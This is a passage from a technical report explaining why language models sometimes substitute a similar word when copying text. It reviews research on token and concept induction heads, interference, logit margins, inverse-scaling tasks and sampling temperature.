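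Guo and colleagues prove a theorem about why this can happen, based on the way computers round numbers. On a calculator that keeps three significant digits, adding 1 to 1,000 still gives 1,000. In the models that the theorem covers, attention adds up contributions from earlier tokens in a similar way, so once a run of identical tokens is long enough, one more doesn't change any of the model's scores. The scores after the last "b" it should write are then the same as the scores just before it. If the model correctly wrote that last "b", it will write another one and keep going.

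The theorem applies to models with no positional encoding, or with a simple kind that adjusts attention by distance and eventually levels off. It also assumes that the point where the count stops changing is small compared with the longest text the model is meant to copy. It doesn't cover RoPE, so it can't explain the commercial models' failures if those models use it.

RoPE models may still have trouble in practice. In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues trained small models on strings of up to 2,000 letters. Near that limit, the RoPE models copied 97% of random strings but only 26% of strings with a single repeated letter, although results varied a lot between the three training runs.

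A smaller model that encodes distance from a starting marker copied every string of that length. It represents the distance with four cycles of 5, 7, 11 and 13 steps, whose combination repeats every 5,005 steps (5 × 7 × 11 × 13). On random strings, it remained accurate up to 5,000 letters, but its accuracy fell to 0.35% at 5,008. Copying by matching letters should not fail at that point, so the model had almost certainly learned to copy by position.

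Guo and colleagues cite a proof by Jelassi and colleagues that a two-layer model can copy very long texts by matching short sequences, as long as no such sequence occurs twice. Most English prose comes close to meeting that condition if the sequences are a few words long. Contracts, forms and style guides often don't, because they repeat the same phrasing with only a word or two changed.

### Interference from similar items

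In texts like these, the competing places tend to contain similar words. Wang and Sun (2025) tested this situation in *Unable to Forget* using an idea from memory research called proactive interference, in which something you learned earlier makes it harder to recall something newer, as when you give your old phone number instead of your new one.

In one experiment, language models read a stream of entries such as "visual art: Braque", "tools: plunger" and "visual art: Pollock", then had to give the latest entry for each category. There were up to 46 categories, with between 3 and 400 entries each. Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of entries, so going from 10 entries to 100 reduced it about as much as going from 4 to 40. Accuracy declined more slowly in larger models, while the size of the context window made no significant difference. Telling the models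 to ignore the earlier entries helped very little.

The wrong answers were mostly earlier entries from the same category. They came from just before the correct entry when there were few entries, and from much further back when there were more. *Learning to Forget* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce this interference, describes the old entries as competing with the current one and suppressing it. The answers alone can't establish suppression, because a model that failed to identify which entry was last would give the same kind of answer.

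Token induction is a plausible explanation, although Wang and Sun didn't examine the models' internals. The words "visual art:" occur up to 400 times, each time with a different continuation. Matching those words finds every entry, and only the order of the entries shows which is the latest.

The experiment also shows how copying from the wrong place can look like a confusion of meanings. Every entry after "visual art:" is related to art, so copying any wrong entry would produce a related word. If a model answers "Pollock" when the latest entry is "Basquiat", an observer might conclude that it remembered "a modern painter" and forgot which one, even if it only copied the wrong entry. The same applies to a style guide in which "in quotation marks" and "in question marks" follow similar wording.

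Wang and Sun argue that interference has an effect separate from length. In one experiment, they kept the text the same and varied only how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was nearly 100% accurate with two categories and below 5% with 46. Because the text didn't change, neither its length nor the number of competing entries can explain the drop. Only the number of answers the model had to find and write increased, so this isn't a clean test of competition.

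Wang and Sun also found that every model's accuracy fell below 40% when each entry was ten words long instead of one. They propose limited memory as the cause, but there may be a simpler explanation. If all ten words had to be right, a 91% chance of getting each one right would lower accuracy to about 40%.

### When the wrong word is nowhere in the text

If a model copies a word from the wrong place, that word must appear elsewhere in the context, probably after wording similar to what precedes the correct word. The errors in Kutomanov's experiment partly fit this description.

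Anyone checking for this has to search everything the model received, including its own earlier replies and instructions the user can't see. The search should also cover pieces of words, because if the tokenizer uses short pieces, the model could have picked up "est" after " qu" from "questionnaire". Finding the word doesn't prove that it caused the error, since "question" is common enough to appear in many long conversations anyway.

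In the original example, "question" isn't in the style guide's only sentence. If the word is also missing from the rest of the context, no induction head can have copied it. A weak or divided lookup could still explain why "quotation" scored too low, but not why "question" came out ahead of every other word. The fuzzy copying that the *Primer* describes might help explain that, because a head attending to "quotation" could raise the scores of related words as well as copying "quotation" itself.

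Wang and Sun also found that, when the prompt held the most entries, models increasingly gave answers that had never appeared in it. Those words must have come from training, though the large number of entries seems to have triggered the errors.

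## How a model copies the meaning of a word

An attention head that copies tokens can only promote words already in the text, but one that copies a word's meaning could also promote words that aren't there, such as a synonym or a translation. Feucht and colleagues found some of these concept induction heads in each of the four open models they examined, alongside ordinary token induction heads.

The models were Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b from Meta, OLMo-2-7b from the Allen Institute for AI, and Pythia-6.9b from the research group EleutherAI. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the weights it learns in training.

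A person can copy the word "windowpane" letter by letter, or recognise it and write it from their knowledge of English. Feucht and colleagues compare the two kinds of head to these two methods. They took the term "dual-route" from a psychological theory of how people read aloud.

### Where a model stores the meaning of a word

Tokenizers split many words into pieces that mean nothing useful by themselves. "Cardinals" becomes "card" and "inals", and Llama-2-7b receives "northeastern" as "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". The model has to work out the meaning from the pieces together. It usually can't do so until the last piece, because it reads from left to right and a word that starts with "card" could still be "cardboard".

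In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) found a trace of this process in the two Llama models. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to recover the token at a given position and the tokens just before it from a model's internal values. The probes' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers at the last token of a word or name made of several tokens, but it didn't drop this way at other tokens.

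The researchers suspect that the model overwrites the separate tokens with a representation of the whole word. But a linear probe can find only information stored in a simple form, so some information about the tokens may remain.

They also used this drop to list the units that each model seems to treat as wholes. The method is rough. On Wikipedia text, about 45% of the units it found in Llama-2-7b were multi-token words or names, compared with only 5% in Llama-3-8b. Llama-3-8b has a vocabulary four times as large, and its list included longer expressions such as "gold medalists". If a model also treats "quotation marks" as a unit, it would store the phrase's meaning at "marks", the word after the one that the slip changes.

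### Testing whether a head carries a whole word

To find heads that carry whole words, Feucht and colleagues used activation patching, which means copying internal values from one run of a model into another to see what they cause. For a text in which the model is about to copy "cardinals", the test works like this:

1. Run the model on the text and record the output of one attention head at the position just before the copied word.
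2. Run the model on a different text and replace that head's output, at the corresponding position, with the recorded one.
3. Check whether "card" has become more likely as the next token.
4. With "card" in place, check whether "inals" has become more likely as the token after it.

An increase at step 3 suggests that the head copies something, but it could be either a token or a word. Step 4 helps distinguish the two. The researchers patch only the position before "card", so any increase in the probability of "inals" must come from what the head supplied before the model had begun the word. A head that carried only the token "card" would not favour "inals" over "board". If the head also promotes "inals", it probably carries a representation of "cardinals".

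This gives each head two scores:

token-copying score = average of [P(r₁) with the patch − P(r₁) without it]

concept-copying score = average of [P(c₂) with the patch − P(c₂) without it]

P stands for probability. In the first formula, r₁ is the next token to copy from a sequence of random tokens. Such a sequence has no overall meaning, so a head that promotes r₁ must be copying the token. In the second formula, c₂ is the second token of a word or name. The researchers didn't use the first token, c₁, because both kinds of head could promote it.

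Feucht and colleagues also measured how much heads raise c₂ for two random tokens in a row, and found weaker effects. This supports their interpretation, because a head that raised c₂ by copying a short list of tokens, "card" then "inals", without representing what they mean together, should do the same for random tokens.

Any one head has a tiny effect. The strongest concept head in Llama-2-7b has a score of 0.0011, so patching it raises the probability of the second token by about a tenth of a percentage point. The next strongest head scores roughly a tenth as high. The later experiments therefore change dozens of heads at once, out of about a thousand in each model.

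The two kinds of head also tend to attend to different tokens. When the model is about to copy "cardinals", a token head attends mainly to "card", the next token to write, while a concept head attends to "inals", the last token, by which point the model has read the whole word. The link between where a head attends and what it copies is noisy but statistically significant for both kinds.

In Llama-2-7b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b, heads with high token-copying scores tended to have low concept-copying scores, but in Llama-3-8b the two scores were unrelated. Each model also has a few heads that seem to copy both tokens and concepts.

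### Disabling each kind of head

If the two kinds of head do different work, disabling them (called ablation) should damage different tasks. Feucht and colleagues replaced each chosen head's output with its average over 1,024 documents, which kept the output typical while removing information about the current text.

They tested the models on numbered lists of ten words. In the translation task, the model received ten French words and the English for the first nine, and had to translate the tenth. In other tasks, it had to give a synonym or an antonym, or repeat the same word. In the nonsense version, each item was two unrelated tokens, such as "any insp" or "comes look". The table gives the results for Llama-2-7b.

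| Task | Example | Token heads disabled | Concept heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense | "comes look" → "comes look" | Accuracy falls fast | Little change |
| Copying English words | "stumble" → "stumble" | Little change | Little change |
| French to English | "chiens" → "dogs" | Accuracy falls much more slowly | Accuracy falls fast |
| Antonyms | "messy" → "neat" | Accuracy falls much more slowly | Accuracy falls fast |
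| Synonyms | | Little change | Accuracy falls fast |

The synonym result is less impressive than it looks, because Llama-2-7b was poor at that task even with all its heads working.

English copying is the task closest to repeating a style guide, and Llama-2-7b could do it with either set of heads disabled. Feucht and colleagues conclude that the two routes work in parallel. Copying "stumble" doesn't require knowing what it means, but a model that retrieves the meaning can usually find the word again, so copying by meaning doesn't have to produce many wrong words.

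The other models fit the pattern less well. In OLMo-2-7b, disabling the concept heads also reduced accuracy on nonsense, which suggests more overlap between the two kinds of head. In Pythia-6.9b, disabling the token heads also damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation for this, but suggest that Pythia's two kinds of head may be partly fused because it was trained on far fewer tokens, 0.3 trillion compared with at least 2 trillion for the other models.

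### Copies that keep the sense and change the wording

In the word-list tests, the models produce one word at a time, after nine correct examples. Feucht and colleagues also had the models copy whole passages with 32 token induction heads, about 3% of the total, disabled. One passage was a sentence from Vladimir Nabokov's novel *Pale Fire*, in which the narrator has reread his comments on a poet's lines and noticed that he borrows some of the poet's light.

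Llama-2-7b copied the sentence exactly with all its heads working. With the 32 heads disabled, it kept the main idea but changed the wording. It left out "not without pleasure", changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines", and moved the "fiery orb" earlier in the sentence. It also replaced Nabokov's "in many cases" with "many times".

Feucht and colleagues note that this last change replaces "cases" with a synonym, "times". It is the result in their experiments that most resembles a near-miss substitution. We know that disabling the heads caused it, because the same model had copied the sentence correctly before. The researchers compare the result to deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which people may read "canary" aloud as "parrot".

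The other models kept less of the meaning. OLMo-2-7b changed what the narrator reread from his own comments to the poet's lines. Pythia-6.9b's narrator found the comments "in general, true" and agreed with them, which the original doesn't say. When the researchers disabled only 16 heads in Pythia and gave it more of the opening words, it copied the passage almost perfectly, misplacing only "in many cases".

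Another version of the test used a short piece of Python code that collects every second item of a list. Llama-3-8b was the only model to rewrite it as equivalent code, reducing the four-line loop to a single line. Llama-2-7b also produced a single line, but it was wrong.

A list of English words gave stranger results. Llama-3-8b copied the words but dropped their numbers. OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b copied none of the words. Llama-2-7b began to write sentences, most of which used a word from the list. The second word on the list was "visage", and the model's second sentence was about a woman whose "face" was covered in bandages, so the model may have retrieved the meaning of "visage" and chosen a more common word for it. This is only one sentence, though, and the sentence before it was about hospital, so the model might have mentioned an accident victim's face anyway.

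These failures seem to conflict with the earlier finding that Llama-2-7b could copy English words without its token heads. The difference may be how much text the model had to generate. In the earlier test, it was given nine correct copies and had to supply only one missing word. When it had to write a whole sentence or list, it could depart from the original at any point, and each change then became part of the text it was continuing.

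### A Spanish word that comes out in Chinese

A paraphrase could still come from a loose association between tokens. To get stronger evidence that the heads carry meanings, Feucht and colleagues patched the heads between translation tasks, following an earlier experiment by Dumas and colleagues.

Each prompt contained five examples of words translated from one language to another, then a new word to translate. In one prompt, the new word was the Spanish "niño" (child), to be translated into Italian. In another, it was a different word in Japanese, to be translated into Chinese. The researchers replaced the outputs of the concept heads at the end of the Japanese-Chinese prompt with the outputs of the same heads at the end of the Spanish-Italian prompt. They repeated this for each new token the model generated.

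The model now wrote the Chinese word for "child". The Spanish and Italian words share no characters with it, so the heads can't have been copying the spelling. If they had carried the Italian word itself, the model should have answered in Italian. The effect was strongest with about 80 heads, the same number at which disabling heads most clearly separated meaning tasks from literal copying. Feucht and colleagues found similar results in Llama-3-8b and with two other language combinations, though the effect varied in strength.

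This satisfies much of the stricter version of the meaning-level account, which requires a representation that would be nearly the same for a translation. But it doesn't show how much these heads contribute when the model copies English into English, because copying, unlike translation, can succeed without anything shared between languages.

#### Heads that carry the task

The model in this experiment also needed a signal that the answer should be in Chinese. Another kind of attention head, the function-vector head, seems to carry information about the task. For example, researchers can take the outputs of these heads from an antonym task and use them to make the model produce antonyms in a new context.

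When Feucht and colleagues patched function-vector heads from a French-to-English translation prompt into a German-to-Russian one, the model still translated the German word, but into English. If the German word were "Hund", the answer would change from the Russian word for "dog" to the English one. Patching the concept heads instead changes which word the model translates but leaves the output language the same.

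The contrast is less clear across languages. Patching function-vector heads from the Spanish-Italian prompt into the Japanese-Chinese one did not change the answer to Italian. Concept patching worked least well for the language combination where function-vector patching worked best. In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept-copying score also had by far the highest function-vector score. Disabling either group of heads damages translation, presumably because the task requires both a meaning and a language to express it in.

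When copying, a model might also retrieve the right word but change it because it has drifted from repeating the text towards paraphrasing it. This would be an error about the task rather than the word, so we might expect it to change other words in the sentence too.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar difference between function-vector heads and induction heads in three models of 3 billion parameters. Disabling function-vector heads did more harm to learning a task from a few examples, while disabling induction heads did more harm to using earlier text to predict the next token. In the two models that had gained layers during training or ran some layers twice, the harm from disabling induction heads grew with the position in the text and eventually exceeded the harm from disabling function-vector heads. A copy always comes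 after its source, so copying happens in the later part of the text, where induction heads matter most. But the experiment did not separate heads that copy tokens from heads that copy meanings.

### Meaning and spelling inside the same word

The word "boat" names a kind of vehicle, but it also starts with "b" and looks like "coat". A model's internal values have to hold information about both meaning and spelling. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) used the two kinds of heads to separate this information in Llama-2-7b.

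Multiplying a head's output weights, O, by its value weights, V, gives a matrix that extracts from a word's internal values whatever that head normally copies. The researchers added up these matrices for the 80 strongest concept heads:

L = sum of (O × V) over the 80 heads

They call L the concept lens, and built a token lens the same way from the 80 strongest token heads. Feucht and colleagues had already used the concept lens to show that the values at "inals" in "cardinals" relate to sport, the Catholic Church or birds, depending on which kind of cardinals the text is about.

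Feucht, Wallace and Bau tested the lenses with an old method that treats words as points in space. If the step from Greece to Athens is the same as the step from China to Beijing, then Athens − Greece + China should land near Beijing. The nearest word was correct 80% of the time with the concept lens, compared with 47% with the model's raw internal values. They searched only the words in that task, which is easier than searching the whole vocabulary.

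The token lens did better on tasks that change a word's spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. It was also much better than the raw values at finding a word's first letter. Token heads therefore seem to copy some information about a word's spelling along with its identity. An imprecise copy of "quotation" might favour another word beginning with "qu", such as "question", although the experiment didn't test copying errors.

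Some relations belong to both kinds of information. Either lens could turn "cow" into "cows", but only the token lens worked for "search" and "searches". Feucht and colleagues suggest that a verb's ending has more to do with grammatical agreement than with meaning. The lenses also failed on some tasks that look simple, and the wrong answer was often one of the words in the sum.

### When the two routes disagree

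In an ordinary copy, both routes should support the source word, so it is hard to tell which one the model relies on. It is easier to tell when the text makes the routes support different words. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) created such a conflict with pronouns in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*.

In one text used by Trinley and colleagues, a technician thinks that "he" has been having a bad day. The next sentence is about a customer, who is "she". The model then has to choose a pronoun for the technician. Repeating the most recent pronoun, which they treat as token copying, gives "she", while retrieving the technician's pronoun, which they treat as concept copying, gives "he".

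This experiment extends the dual-route experiments but doesn't strictly replicate them. The pronouns are single tokens, so the researchers couldn't test whether a head promotes the second token of a word. They looked for heads whose outputs raised the probability of the relevant pronoun when patched into a version of the text with its sentences reordered. They then disabled the heads with the strongest effect. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after.

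| Model | Concept heads disabled | Accuracy | Token heads disabled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 11 | 94 → 16 | 72 | 80 → 44 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11 | 80 → 16 | 41 | 34 → 8 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 16 | 98 → 70 | 61 | 68 → 64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29 | 88 → 30 | 1 | 46 → 90 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23 | 98 → 86 | 49 | 80 → 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 100 → 96 | 21 | 48 → 76 |

(For the token heads of OLMo-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the paper also prints changes of −36 and +40 points, which don't match these accuracies.)

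In four of the six models, disabling a small group of concept heads had a large effect, while disabling the same number of random heads had almost none. The effect was modest in Gemma, and in Llama-3.1-8B it was no larger than the effect of disabling random heads. Token copying seems to be spread over many heads that each contribute little. In OLMo-2-1B, disabling 72 random heads lowered accuracy by 22 points, so much of the 36-point drop may come from general damage to the model.

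Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B became more accurate without their token heads. In Qwen, removing a single head raised the number of correct answers from 23 to 45 out of 50. Trinley and colleagues conclude that the two routes compete, and that the token route was pulling these models towards the wrong pronoun. So a route through meaning may prevent some wrong words as well as cause others, for instance when a token head is copying from the wrong place.

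The concept route can also cause errors. Trinley and colleagues looked for the influence of stereotypes, such as a tendency to call a technician "he" whatever the text says. Inside the models, this influence overlapped with the correct link between the technician and the pronoun, while the preference for the latest pronoun was largely separate. The researchers argue that stereotypes use the concept route. If so, that route can supply an association from training instead of what the text contains, which is one way a word that appears nowhere in the context could enter a copy.

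One analysis, which included models of up to 72 billion parameters, predicted their choice of pronoun from three tendencies: to use the pronoun given for that person, the most recent one, or the stereotypical one. Its predictions closely matched the models' behaviour. But the experiments that disabled attention heads used only models of up to 13 billion parameters, so they provide no direct evidence of separate concept heads in larger models.

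*France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) examined the induction heads that Feucht and colleagues had identified in Llama-2-7b. When two sentences listed countries in matching wording, the heads attended strongly to the earlier mention of the repeated country, but they did not in a control version. This fits the idea that token copying depends on the exact wording, but it only shows where the heads attend, not what would happen without them.

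### From damaged models to an ordinary slip

The paraphrases came from models in which 32 heads had lost all information about the text at every position. They show what the meaning route can produce when the token route is badly weakened. But a model that writes "question marks" in an otherwise perfect paragraph has all its heads working. For the same explanation to apply to that single wrong word, the token route would have to weaken for a moment and then recover.

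Even then, the meaning route would often supply the source word, as it did in the English word lists. It would lead to a substitution only if the meaning it carried were vague enough to fit another word, or if the model preferred a different word for the same meaning. In the style-guide sentence, "inverted commas" would be an obvious candidate. It is much less clear whether copying the meaning would ever produce "question marks".

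Feucht and colleagues also printed just a handful of paraphrases, produced with some randomness in the choice of each token, and didn't count how many changed words were synonyms, how many were unrelated and how many only looked similar. Such a count would be easy to make with the same open models, and it could show whether disabling 4 or 8 heads instead of 32 ever changes a single word in an otherwise correct sentence.

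The word's length in tokens may matter most for the example. Feucht and colleagues repeated the ablations in Llama-2-7b with words of one, two and three tokens. The two kinds of head were still distinct for single-token words, but less so, and disabling the concept heads did less harm to the translation of single-token French words. They suggest that token heads may help copy meaning in these cases. This makes sense because the next token and the last token of a single-token word are the same, so a head that attends to either reads the same stored values.

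GPT-2's tokenizer encodes " quotation" as one token, which is the case where the two routes would be hardest to tell apart. Llama-2-7b has a smaller vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so its tokenizer may well split the word, which would make the model better suited to these tests.

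## How the wrong word wins

An attention head can affect the next word only by changing the logits, whether it copies a token or a meaning. The wrong word can appear in the copy because its logit is higher than the source word's, because the program draws it at random, or because a software fault discards the source word.

### Adding up the scores

Every attention head and every layer adds its output to the same list of numbers, the x in the formula for GPT-2's logits. Each token's logit is the inner product of x, after normalisation, with a vector for that token. The inner product of a sum is the sum of the inner products, so we can divide each logit into contributions from different parts of the model.

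The table uses invented numbers for the point just after the model has written "Put the title of a short poem in" for the second time. "General expectation" covers everything the model would predict without copying, including grammar and the fixed number that makes common tokens likelier in every context. The table lists "inverted" because it is the first word of "inverted commas".

| Contribution | "quotation" | "question" | "inverted" |
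|---|---|---|---|
| Token copying | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Meaning copying | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| General expectation | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Logit | 18 | 8 | 6 |

The source margin is 10, so "question" has almost no chance of being chosen. If token copying contributed nothing, the logits would be 9, 7 and 6. "Quotation" would still be the most likely word, but sampling would produce "question" about 11% of the time. If meaning copying also contributed nothing, only the general expectation would remain, and "question" would have the highest logit by 1.

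Real models are more complicated than this sum. Normalisation divides x by its standard deviation, which depends on all the contributions together, so a very large contribution from one part shrinks the effect of the others. Later layers also respond to what earlier layers have added, and some heads copy both tokens and meanings. But the sum does show why a weak lookup doesn't have to produce an error, since the rival word also needs support from somewhere.

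### Why related words get similar scores

Leaving aside the fixed numbers, the difference between two tokens' logits depends on the difference between their vectors:

logit of "quotation" − logit of "question" = (vector of "quotation" − vector of "question") · normalised x

If the two words' vectors are nearly the same, their scores differ only slightly for almost any x, and whatever raises one score also raises the other.

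Training tends to give similar vectors to words that follow similar text. Each time "quotation" is the next word in a training text, training moves its vector towards the x that the model computed from the words before it. GPT-2 also uses the same vectors for input words as for scoring possible next words, so a word's vector also depends on what comes after it, and both "quotation" and "question" often come before "marks". GPT-2's published weights make it easy to calculate how similar their vectors are.

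Even when two words have similar vectors, a head can copy the right one by adding something to x that lies along the difference between the vectors, which raises the score of "quotation" relative to "question". A less precise head, whose output points only towards words of this general kind, would raise both scores.

The vectors also limit which combinations of scores a model can produce. GPT-2's smallest version has about 50,000 tokens but only 768 numbers in each vector, so it can't set every token's score independently. Researchers call this the softmax bottleneck. *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks to Efficiently Improve the Next Word* (2023) illustrates it with an example from Chang and McCallum, in which the next word should be either "king" or "woman". In GPT-2, the vectors for "king", "woman", "queen" and "man" form something like a parallelogram, because the step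 from "man" to "king" is about the same as the step from "woman" to "queen". If it were exact, then for any x (again ignoring the fixed numbers):

logit of "king" + logit of "woman" = logit of "queen" + logit of "man"

If "king" and "woman" each had a logit of 10, the logits of "queen" and "man" would add up to 20, so at least one of those would be 10 or more. The model therefore couldn't rank both "king" and "woman" above both "queen" and "man".

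Most copying has a single right answer, and the model can put "king" alone at the top. The bottleneck could matter when attention heads split a lookup between two places in the text, because a third word might then score as well as the two the heads are attending to. This is one possible way for a word that appears nowhere in the context to get into a copy. For it to explain "question", that word would have to lie between "quotation" and some other candidate in the same way.

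One remedy is to score the words in the context separately, so that copying depends less on these vectors. *Revisiting the Architectures* reports that models that do this, called pointer networks, consistently improved GPT-2's next-word predictions. According to *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), earlier researchers used pointers mostly to handle rare words, and the approach then largely fell out of favour. The paper revives it with a separate copying component, which let models that attend only to a sliding window of recent text match ordinary models that attend to everything. If similar vectors cause near-miss substitutions, models with a separate copying score should make fewer of them, which would be worth measuring.

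### The pull of familiar wording

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues predicted that language models would do worse when the correct answer is an unlikely piece of text, because training rewards them for predicting the word sequences found on the internet. They expected this even in tasks like copying, where the correct answer doesn't depend on how likely the text is. They also expected unlikely inputs to cause trouble, but less than unlikely outputs.

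*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 decoded messages in a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely sequence of words.

Decoding a cipher is harder than copying, though, because the answer isn't in the prompt. Random strings are about as unlikely as text can be, yet DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied 99% of them perfectly in tests by Zhang and colleagues. So unlikely text isn't necessarily hard to copy. A model may be more likely to substitute familiar wording when the source closely resembles it, and random strings usually don't resemble anything familiar.

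#### Copying a sentence that contains a mistake

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks at which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winning tasks, chosen from 99 submissions.

One winner, Resisting Correction, tests for almost exactly the error this report covers. The prompt tells the model to repeat the input and shows it some sentences with correct copies, followed by a sentence with something odd in it, such as "We suspect that larger language models will follow prios over directions." The copy has already reached "follow", and the researchers compare the probabilities of only two possible next words, "prios", which is in the source, and "priors", which isn't.

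Memo Trap uses famous sayings. In a typical prompt, the model is told to write a quote that ends in the word "heavy", and the quote begins "Absence makes the heart grow". The model should choose "heavy" over "fonder". The familiar version comes from training, so this task isn't copying, but the same kind of expectation conflicts with an instruction.

People had no difficulty with either task. In Resisting Correction, small models usually repeated the odd word correctly, while larger ones failed more often. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models learn stronger priors in training and so rely less on the prompt. Training to follow instructions made this worse in two families of models. McKenzie and colleagues also show GPT-4 correcting a spelling mistake it should have repeated. On Memo Trap, GPT-4 did worse than chance and worse than every GPT-3 model.

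The trend didn't hold everywhere. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) gives the percentage accuracy of four sizes of Google's PaLM model. Guessing would score 50%.

| PaLM's size in parameters | Resisting Correction | Memo Trap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 92.6 | 54.6 |
| 8 billion | 72.8 | 33.5 |
| 62 billion | 76.7 | 31.0 |
| 540 billion | 82.7 | 40.2 |

The largest version regained some of the lost accuracy but still preferred the wrong word in about one case in six on Resisting Correction, even though the right word was a few lines above. These rates don't apply to ordinary copying, because every test sentence contained an oddity and the wrong word was the obvious correction. The test also compares only these two words, so the preferred word wasn't necessarily the model's top choice.

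#### Newer models

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) repeated these tasks with Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini, which can write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers varied how much the models reasoned rather than model size. All three models did better on Resisting Correction with more reasoning, but the trends on the contest's other tests of strong expectations were mixed.

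This is encouraging, but reasoning lets the model note that the mistake is deliberate before it starts copying. A chatbot that repeats a long document without reasoning first has no such chance at each word. GPT-5.5's unnecessary edits while repairing programs also suggest that newer models still sometimes change text they should leave alone, though an edit to code may be a deliberate improvement.

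#### Is "question marks" the familiar phrase?

"Priors" is clearly more familiar than "prios", but it isn't clear whether "question marks" is more familiar than "quotation marks". "Question" is more common than "quotation", but it usually occurs without "marks". Counts of word pairs from a large collection of web text, such as the trillion-word collection behind Norvig's *Natural Language Corpus Data*, could show which phrase is more common on the web.

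Even then, the count wouldn't show which word is more likely here. After "Put the title of a short poem in", a model trained on many style guides should give "quotation" a much higher probability than "question", however often each phrase occurs elsewhere. If so, the general expectation supports the source word, and the numbers in the first table favored "question" too much.

The common expression "in question", as in "the poem in question", may work somewhat in the other direction. The model has to choose between the two words before it writes "marks", so the word "in" could by itself raise the score of "question". A model that takes the whole sentence into account should largely discount this, but some parts of the network may respond mainly to the last word or two.

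A simple test would be to reword the source as "Put quotation marks around the title of a short poem". If the model then made the slip much less often, that would favour the token-level account, because the new wording removes "in" without changing the meaning.

#### Words that were unlikely the first time

A model that draws words at random sometimes picks an unlikely one. Suppose that when it first wrote the style-guide sentence, it gave "question" a probability of 60% and "quotation" 10%, but drew "quotation". "Question" was six times as likely, so its logit was about 1.8 higher.

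When the model copies the sentence, the words just before the gap are the same, so its general expectation will probably favour "question" by a similar amount. The copying heads must contribute more than about 1.8 to bring the source margin above zero. They normally contribute much more than that, but the source word starts at a disadvantage that the words around it don't have.

The same would be true of a surprising word written by a human author. But this explanation doesn't apply if the program always picks the most likely token, because every word of the original was then the model's most likely option. Anyone who saved the probabilities when the model wrote the original could check whether errors in the copy tend to fall on the words that were least likely.

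### How wide the margins are

The source margin is how far the source token's score exceeds that of the highest-scoring alternative. Zhang and colleagues measured it while Qwen3-8B copied text. Most correctly copied tokens had large positive margins. When the model replaced a token in the middle of a passage, the margin was typically slightly below zero. When it continued past the end of a passage, where it should have stopped, the next source token's margin was often slightly above zero.

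The program always picked the token with the highest logit (greedy decoding), so the margin was necessarily below zero whenever it wrote a wrong token. But the margin was usually not far below zero, which means the right word was still a close competitor.

A near tie counts against the explanation that the copying heads attended strongly to the wrong place in the text, because we would then expect the wrong word to win easily. It fits better with a weak or divided lookup, or with a strong prediction of the wrong word that almost exactly balanced the copying. It doesn't show whether the heads were copying tokens or meanings, because either kind of contribution could be too weak.

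#### Nudging the scores

Zhang and colleagues also experimented with changing the margins. Their add-on, CopyGen, doesn't change the model itself. When the last few tokens of the output match the source, CopyGen proposes a stretch of source text to copy and checks it one token at a time. A small trained network raises or lowers the source margin at each token by up to 8, and the add-on accepts the stretch up to the first token whose adjusted margin isn't above zero.

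They compared this with adding 1 to every margin. The table shows exact match for Qwen3-8B in per cent. The first column of results is the average for contracts, scientific articles and code.

| Adjustment | Documents and code | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0 | 67.2 |
| Add 1 to every margin | 59.5 | 71.2 |
| Trained adjustment | 72.9 | 90.4 |

The trained adjustment raised the number of perfect copies of the 250 random strings from 168 to 226, so a limited change to the scores was enough to repair many of the failures.

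Adding 1 produced only ten more perfect copies. If most of the wrong tokens had been within 1 of the right ones, we might expect more. Zhang and colleagues explain that the rule also makes the model more likely to keep copying when it should stop, because the margins for wrong tokens overlap with the margins at the end of a passage. Another possible explanation is that "near zero" includes margins several points below zero, which is still close compared with the margins of most correct tokens.

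#### A near miss in a meaningless string

The model that wrote "Ipv" for "IPv" in a random string copied everything around the error correctly. When CopyGen raised the margin at that point, the model produced the right letters.

The string as a whole has no meaning, so the model can't have remembered its meaning and reworded it. Substitutions that look like near misses can therefore happen in text where the meaning-level account explains very little.

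But "IPv" has some meaning, since it occurs in "IPv4" and "IPv6", the names of two versions of the internet protocol. People sometimes write these names with a small "p", so a model could have learned that "IPv" and "Ipv" are versions of the same thing, and their vectors may be similar for that reason. The pull of familiar wording explains the error less well, because the model changed the standard spelling to a less common one. This is only one error and may not be typical.

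### When chance picks the word

Many chatbots draw each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so they can pick a wrong word even when the right one is more likely. The risk depends on a setting called the temperature. The program divides every logit by the temperature before it applies softmax, so a temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even likelier. At a temperature of zero, the program always picks the most likely token.

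If there is only one serious rival, its chance of getting into the copy is:

chance of the rival = 1 / (1 + e^(source margin / temperature))

The table applies this to some invented margins.

| Source margin | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0045% | 0.00006% |
| 5 | 0.67% | 0.08% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 27% | 19% |
| −0.5 | 62% | 67% |

Lowering the temperature helps as long as the source word is more probable than its rival. In the last row the rival is more probable, so a lower temperature makes the error more likely, and at zero the error would happen every time.

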